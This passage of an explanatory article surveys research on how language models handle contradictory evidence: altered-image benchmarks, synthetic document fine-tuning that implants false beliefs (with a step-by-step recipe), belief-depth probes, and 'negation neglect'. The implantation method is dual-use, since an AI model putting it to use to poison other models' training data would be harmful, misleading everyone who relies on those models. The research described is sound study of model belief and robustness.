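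These results are weak evidence about stored knowledge, because the models were right on only 53.4% of unaltered scans. Gemma-3-12B was right on 67% of the altered scans but only 31% of the normal ones, as expected if it tends to report a mismatch whatever the image. A model's failures on altered images can count as resistance only if it can do the task on normal ones.

PriVE-Bench also tests whether a closer view helps, by giving the models a crop of the relevant area or adding an enlarged view of it. With the better of the two, accuracy rose by 4.5 points for GPT-5 and 11.8 for Claude Sonnet 4. Of the six open models, one gained half a point and the other five did worse than with the plain image. For InternVL3.5-38B, the crop reduced the number of expected answers, but accuracy also fell because the model gave more unclear or off-target replies. A detector that counted only expected answers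 would have recorded this as an improvement.

Showing the normal and altered images side by side raised the scores of seven of the eight models by 0.7 to 11.4 points. But it made the questions about missing parts harder, perhaps because the normal image reinforced the models' prior expectations.

### Which form of response this is

A model shown a picture of a four-eared rabbit should report four ears for that rabbit and still answer that rabbits in general have two. Confining the new information to one case would be narrowing if the evidence applied more widely, but here it is correct. The errors come from models that fail to report four ears even for the rabbit in the picture.

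Most of these errors look like ignoring, because the models give the number they would give for the unaltered picture and don't object to the image. But a model that never encoded the extra ears would give the same answer as one that encoded them and didn't use them, and only the second has failed to respond to evidence it had.

Reframing is also hard to rule out, because most of the tests called for a single word or number. If a model treated a fifth leg as a drawing error, or assumed that a missing leg was hidden behind another, its answer would not have shown this. It would help to follow the count with a question about whether anything in the picture is unusual. If the response includes the fifth leg, the model has encoded it, and the explanation may show why the model left it out of the count.

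In one experiment by Vo's group, reframing did appear in the model's replies. Before asking o4-mini about an altered animal, the researchers showed it two labelled examples, one with four legs and one with five. In some replies, o4-mini questioned whether the labels were right, even when the leg count was marked as verified. With the verified labels, its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 2.6%.

When the prompt also included a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs, o4-mini gave the usual number in 13% of its answers, down from 97%. But its accuracy reached only 8%, so nearly four in five answers were some other wrong number. With the same examples and hint, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%. This does not prove that GPT-4.1 had started to count, because three-quarters of the altered animals were mammals with five legs, and it could have copied that number from an example.

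## Training on documents that contradict what the model knows

The tests so far put the contradictory input in the context and left the model's weights unchanged. A developer can also train a model further on documents that contradict its earlier training data. Those documents are not in the context when the model answers a question, and they affect its answer only through the changed weights. A researcher therefore has to compare the trained model with the original, instead of deleting the input and running the same model again.

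Shi's fine-tuned models could repeat a person's new citizenship but rarely drew the right conclusions from it. Training on a wider range of documents can change a model more deeply, though some of these changes show up only in certain tasks.

### How to implant a false claim

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on thousands of invented documents that treat one claim as true. Safety researchers use it to give models false beliefs, such as the belief that nobody is testing them, and then study how the models behave. It also suits the study of contradictory training data, because researchers choose the claim and control how the documents present it.

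Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted claims such as the one that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (177°C). For each claim, they took the following steps:

1. They prepared a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. A language model listed types of document that could exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and came up with specific ideas for each type.
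3. The language model wrote the documents, each about 500 tokens long, then criticised and revised them.
4. The researchers added a short marker to the start of each document and mixed 40,000 of the documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
5. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model, to predict this text one token at a time.

The last step works by lowering the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a document:

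loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens)

The sum covers the document's N tokens, so the loss falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that come next. The formula doesn't depend on whether the text is true. The researchers left the marker out of the sum, so the model learned to expect the claim after the marker without learning to write the marker. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.

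Belief in a claim usually appeared after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. A model trained on paraphrases of the original description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but it used the claim much less in related tasks.

Results were much the same whether the documents cited famous people and institutions, invented ones or none at all. A Bayesian would give more credence to a claim with reputable backing, so the model does not seem to have taken the credibility of its sources into account during training.

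### Testing belief depth

Belief depth is the extent to which an implanted claim behaves like real knowledge when the model uses it, when it is challenged, and in how the network represents it internally. It is described by results on different tests, whereas belief weight expresses resistance to evidence as a number of observations.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model used a false claim by giving it tasks where the claim matters but isn't mentioned. For the cake claim, they asked for smart oven code, temperature-related safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The claim affects the estimate only indirectly, because an oven's working life depends on how hot it runs. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers.

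To test whether the model would keep the implanted claims when challenged, they told it that its training had included something false, asked it to find the falsehood in a passage containing the claim, or had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. They also implanted six of the claims in a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, and asked it to think critically for increasing lengths of time. On the cake claim, it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. Reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens had no consistent effect, and the model switched positions partway through in at most 10% of cases. In the earlier experiment with background stories, by contrast, written reasoning could lead a model to call a new fact fictional and return to the old one.

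To test whether the model's representation of each claim resembled real knowledge, they trained a truth probe on ordinary facts and applied it to pairs of statements about the claim. In the cake example, one statement gives the baking temperature as 450°F and the other as 350°F. The claim passes if the probe classifies the 450°F statement as true and the 350°F statement as false.

### Plausible and implausible claims

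The researchers implanted 24 claims, usually one at a time. Five concerned events after the model's training cutoff, so nothing it had learned contradicted them directly. Five changed the outcome of an earlier event, such as the 2022 vote in which Kansas rejected an amendment to remove abortion protections. Five were subtle technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The other nine were egregious, meaning they contradicted basic knowledge. They included the cake claim and claims that gravity follows an inverse-cube law and that the Berlin Wall was a hoax.

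They compared document training with prompting and mechanistic editing. For prompting, they put the claim in the system prompt, using the most effective of 20 prompts Claude wrote. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit to change weights in a single layer so that the model's representation of a subject, such as the best temperature for baking cakes, leads to a new answer.

| Test | Prompting | Document training |
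|---|---|---|
| Related tasks | Model uses the claim, unless it is egregious | Model uses the claim, unless it is egregious |
| Warning that training included something false | Belief falls substantially | Belief falls slightly |
| Critique of a text containing the claim | Model often rejects the claim | Model usually misses the falsehood, unless the claim is egregious |
| Four-turn debate | Model often abandons the claim | Model keeps most claims, but is less reliable on egregious ones |
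| Truth probe | Claim scores as true, unless it is among the most egregious | Claim scores as true, unless it is among the most egregious |
| Stricter probe | Detects the falsehoods | Misses all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events |

Mechanistic editing did poorly throughout. It often changed one detail of a story but not the rest, probably because it replaces single associations and each claim came with a whole narrative.

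Document training instilled a false claim more firmly when the original model had already given the false answer more probability in multiple-choice questions, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests. Success with claims about events after the cutoff is therefore weaker evidence that the training works, because the original model already rated many of them as plausible.

For the stricter probe, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, then trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, using both the implanted claims and ordinary facts. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. A probe that can pick out an implanted falsehood does not prove that the model disbelieves it. One probe relied partly on a feature for hypothetical scenarios, which could indicate reframing. But it also relied on features for what is normal or conventional,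 perhaps because the invented documents used words for surprise unusually often.

Belief in the implanted claims still fell substantially when a search tool returned a detailed account of the truth. However, the original model's belief in most of the false claims rose by about as much when the tool returned support for them, so the fall probably reflects a general readiness to accept search results. Pointing out that a claim conflicted with other facts reduced belief less. The trained model often replied that the matter required "a nuanced understanding" and kept both ideas. This resembles widening, since it makes the claim vague enough to fit the contrary fact.

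Some of the challenges were also easy to withstand. In one debate about the Kansas vote, Claude mostly argued that a margin of 52% to 48% was too narrow to change the law so quickly. It did not say that voters had rejected the amendment, so the model could answer the objections without defending the false result.

### The inverse-cube law

According to Newton's law, the gravitational force between two masses is proportional to 1/r², where r is the distance between them. The implanted claim was that the force is proportional to 1/r³. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter under the true law and to an eighth under the false one.

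After training, the model used the false inverse-cube law of gravity to solve physics problems. Slocum and colleagues also report that the model's beliefs about gravity affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when they gave the model a text containing the law and asked what was false, it could identify the law as the error.

This is the clearest evidence of narrowing, because both responses concern the same equation and come from the same weights. The model calculated with the false law, so it had not ignored its training, but it could still recognise that law as an error, so it had not lost the old belief. The researchers gave it no new evidence about gravity between the two tests, only a different task. The experiment on dates is weaker evidence, because stating the year and choosing a verb's tense may be separate habits. Keeping the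 true law was not a mistake here, because the training documents were wrong, but a model could just as easily confine a true correction to certain tasks.

Models trained on more plausible claims usually failed to find the falsehood when given a similar instruction to find an error. The model trained on the Kansas claim, for instance, questioned a detail about a six-week abortion ban and then repeated that the amendment had passed. This suggests that the instruction may not be enough to explain why the gravity model rejected what its text stated. A more direct control would be to give that model a text with the correct law and see whether it rejects that too.

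The model appeared to have updated when it was given physics problems but not when it was asked for critiques, so either test alone would have been misleading. To find where the new belief applies, a researcher has to test the model in several settings where the two laws lead to different answers. The table gives four possible tests.

| Task | Answer under the inverse-square law | Answer under the inverse-cube law |
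|---|---|---|
| Calculate the force after the distance doubles | One quarter | One eighth |
| Find the error in a text with the inverse-cube law | The law is wrong | The law is correct |
| Find the error in a text with the inverse-square law | The law is correct | The law is wrong |
| Calculate the year of an invented planet four times as far from the sun as the Earth | 8 Earth years | 16 Earth years |

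The last row assumes circular orbits, for which the length of the year grows as r^1.5 under the true law and as r² under the false one. This question is useful because it doesn't mention the law, and the planet is invented so that the model can't recall the answer.

### Belief or role-play

A model might also pass many of these tests by role-playing someone who believes the claim. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that existing tests cannot distinguish this from actual belief.

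Slocum and colleagues tried to distinguish belief from pretence by telling a model that hadn't been trained on the documents to pretend that the claims were true. It kept up the pretence well on direct questions but poorly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. It was also much less likely to keep pretending when a false answer would cause real harm. The document-trained models were more likely to stick to the false answer in those cases, at least for subtle claims and claims about earlier events. The LessWrong post considers a similar check, using beliefs that a model would consider harmful, but calls it only a slight improvement because models don't always refuse to role-play such beliefs.

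### When the model ignores the correction

Slocum and colleagues also tried starting every training document with a warning that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The warning weakened belief only in egregious claims. When the researchers asked models directly whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised them as false.

In May 2026, another group studied this effect in more detail and named it negation neglect. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook. They generated documents that presented each claim as true, then added several sentences at the start and end saying that the claim was false and that readers should not believe it. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B on each claim's documents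 and asked each copy 50 questions, including some that tested whether it was only repeating the claim.

| What the model received | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Labelled documents in the context, without training | 15.3% |
| Training on documents without labels | 92.4% |
| Training on documents labelled false | 88.6% |
| Training on documents that also gave the true version of events | 39.9% |
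| Training on documents that denied the claim within the sentence | 0% and 7% (two claims) |

Labelling the documents reduced the increase in belief by only about 4%. Belief stayed similarly high when a denial came immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. The model could understand the labels, since it mostly rejected the claims when the labelled documents were in its context. In a smaller Qwen model, belief also rose from 12% to more than 97% even when the documents called the claim fictional or gave it a 3% chance of being true.

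Models did learn the denial when it was in the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold." The 7% figure in the table comes from documents stating that an invented person, Brennan Holloway, was not a dentist. The trained model denied that Holloway was a dentist in open-ended answers but still wrote "dentist" when filling in a blank. The researchers think training had linked the name with dentistry. When they left words about dentistry out of the loss, belief fell to 1.6%.

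To predict a labelled document well, a model has to predict a long, confident account of Sheeran's victory, but it could do this while still treating the account as false. To test whether this is possible, the researchers trained a model on labelled documents about an eruption of Mount Vesuvius in 2015, together with 150 questions whose answers did not endorse the claim. The loss on new labelled documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as when training without the questions. The model could therefore predict the documents equally well without asserting the claim when asked.

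When the researchers removed the 150 questions and continued training, belief in the eruption rose quickly. They conclude that training has an inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions over others) towards solutions in which the claim is true. They do not yet know where this bias comes from.

These documents state a claim and say that it is false. The model ignores the correction, and its later answers reflect only the claim. A document that labels its claim false gives no reason to believe it, so the model should keep its old answer. A detector that counted every changed answer as an update would give this model a nearly perfect score.

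The form of the correction can matter. *gabeorosan's Shortform* describes informal experiments, inspired by this work, in which models mostly ignored a plain denial. Belief fell significantly when the added text attributed the document to a known fiction author or had a credible expert call it false. Slocum and colleagues prevented implantation entirely by training on chats that instructed the model to pretend the claim was true. They suggest that the model learned the claim as part of a role, which left its ordinary answers unchanged.

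A model can also reinterpret a claim it learned in training, even without a label. A researcher who worked on negation neglect trained Kimi K2.5 on documents claiming that an earthquake destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked about major events in the city that year, the model often recalled the earthquake in its written reasoning, then dismissed it as fiction, for example as the plot of the film *San Andreas*. The researcher later suspected that the training had been too weak.

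### Damage to unrelated knowledge

A changed answer can also be a side effect of damage. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, trained GPT-2 models on 2,000 facts, then on new ones, and checked whether the models still knew the original ones. After training on 1,000 new facts that contradicted nothing, GPT-2 small still got about 93% of the old facts right, or 98% when the researchers changed only parts of the network that earlier training had used little.

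Training on as few as 10 to 100 facts that contradicted what the model had learned reduced its accuracy on unrelated facts to below 60%. Changing only little-used parts of the network did not prevent the damage. The larger GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which has six billion weights, showed the same pattern. The models needed about twice as many passes through the data to learn contradictory facts as to learn other new facts, so extra training could explain some of the damage. However, the damage also occurred with a lighter form of fine-tuning that used the same settings for both kinds of fact.

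A model's internal state differs when a fact contradicts what it knows. Clemente and colleagues trained simple classifiers to sort facts as familiar, new or contradictory, using a model's activations and its gradients, which indicate how training on a fact would change the weights. The classifiers were 94.7% accurate for the original GPT-2 and 99.5% accurate for a fine-tuned version. The new facts may have been easy to spot because they featured invented names such as "Sylvan Myrthil". Even so, a developer could use a similar classifier to set aside contradictory documents for checking before training on them.

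GPT-2 is small and old, and implanting one claim in a larger model may do less harm. But general benchmarks can miss the harm it does. Sutradhar and Roger trained copies of Qwen3-8B on one false claim each. Scores on three benchmarks of knowledge, science and mathematics hardly changed, but the models became worse at telling real things from invented ones. The researchers asked whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional things was real, and calculated:

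separation = average P("real") for real things − average P("real") for fictional things

A separation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the model cannot tell them apart at all.

If a model trained on the cake claim answers 450°F, it may have learned that claim, or it may have become more willing to accept false claims in general. To find out, a researcher can ask it about falsehoods that the training documents never mentioned and about unrelated true facts. The researcher should also ask the same questions of a copy trained on an equal amount of text that doesn't contradict what the model knows, because any further training can change some answers. If the model has updated, only its answers about cakes and whatever depends on them should differ from the copy's.

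Sutradhar and Roger found some evidence of such a specific change inside the network. When a model trained on one false claim processed other false claims, words such as "false" and "wrong" still appeared in its internal readings, but they did not appear when it processed the claim it had learned.
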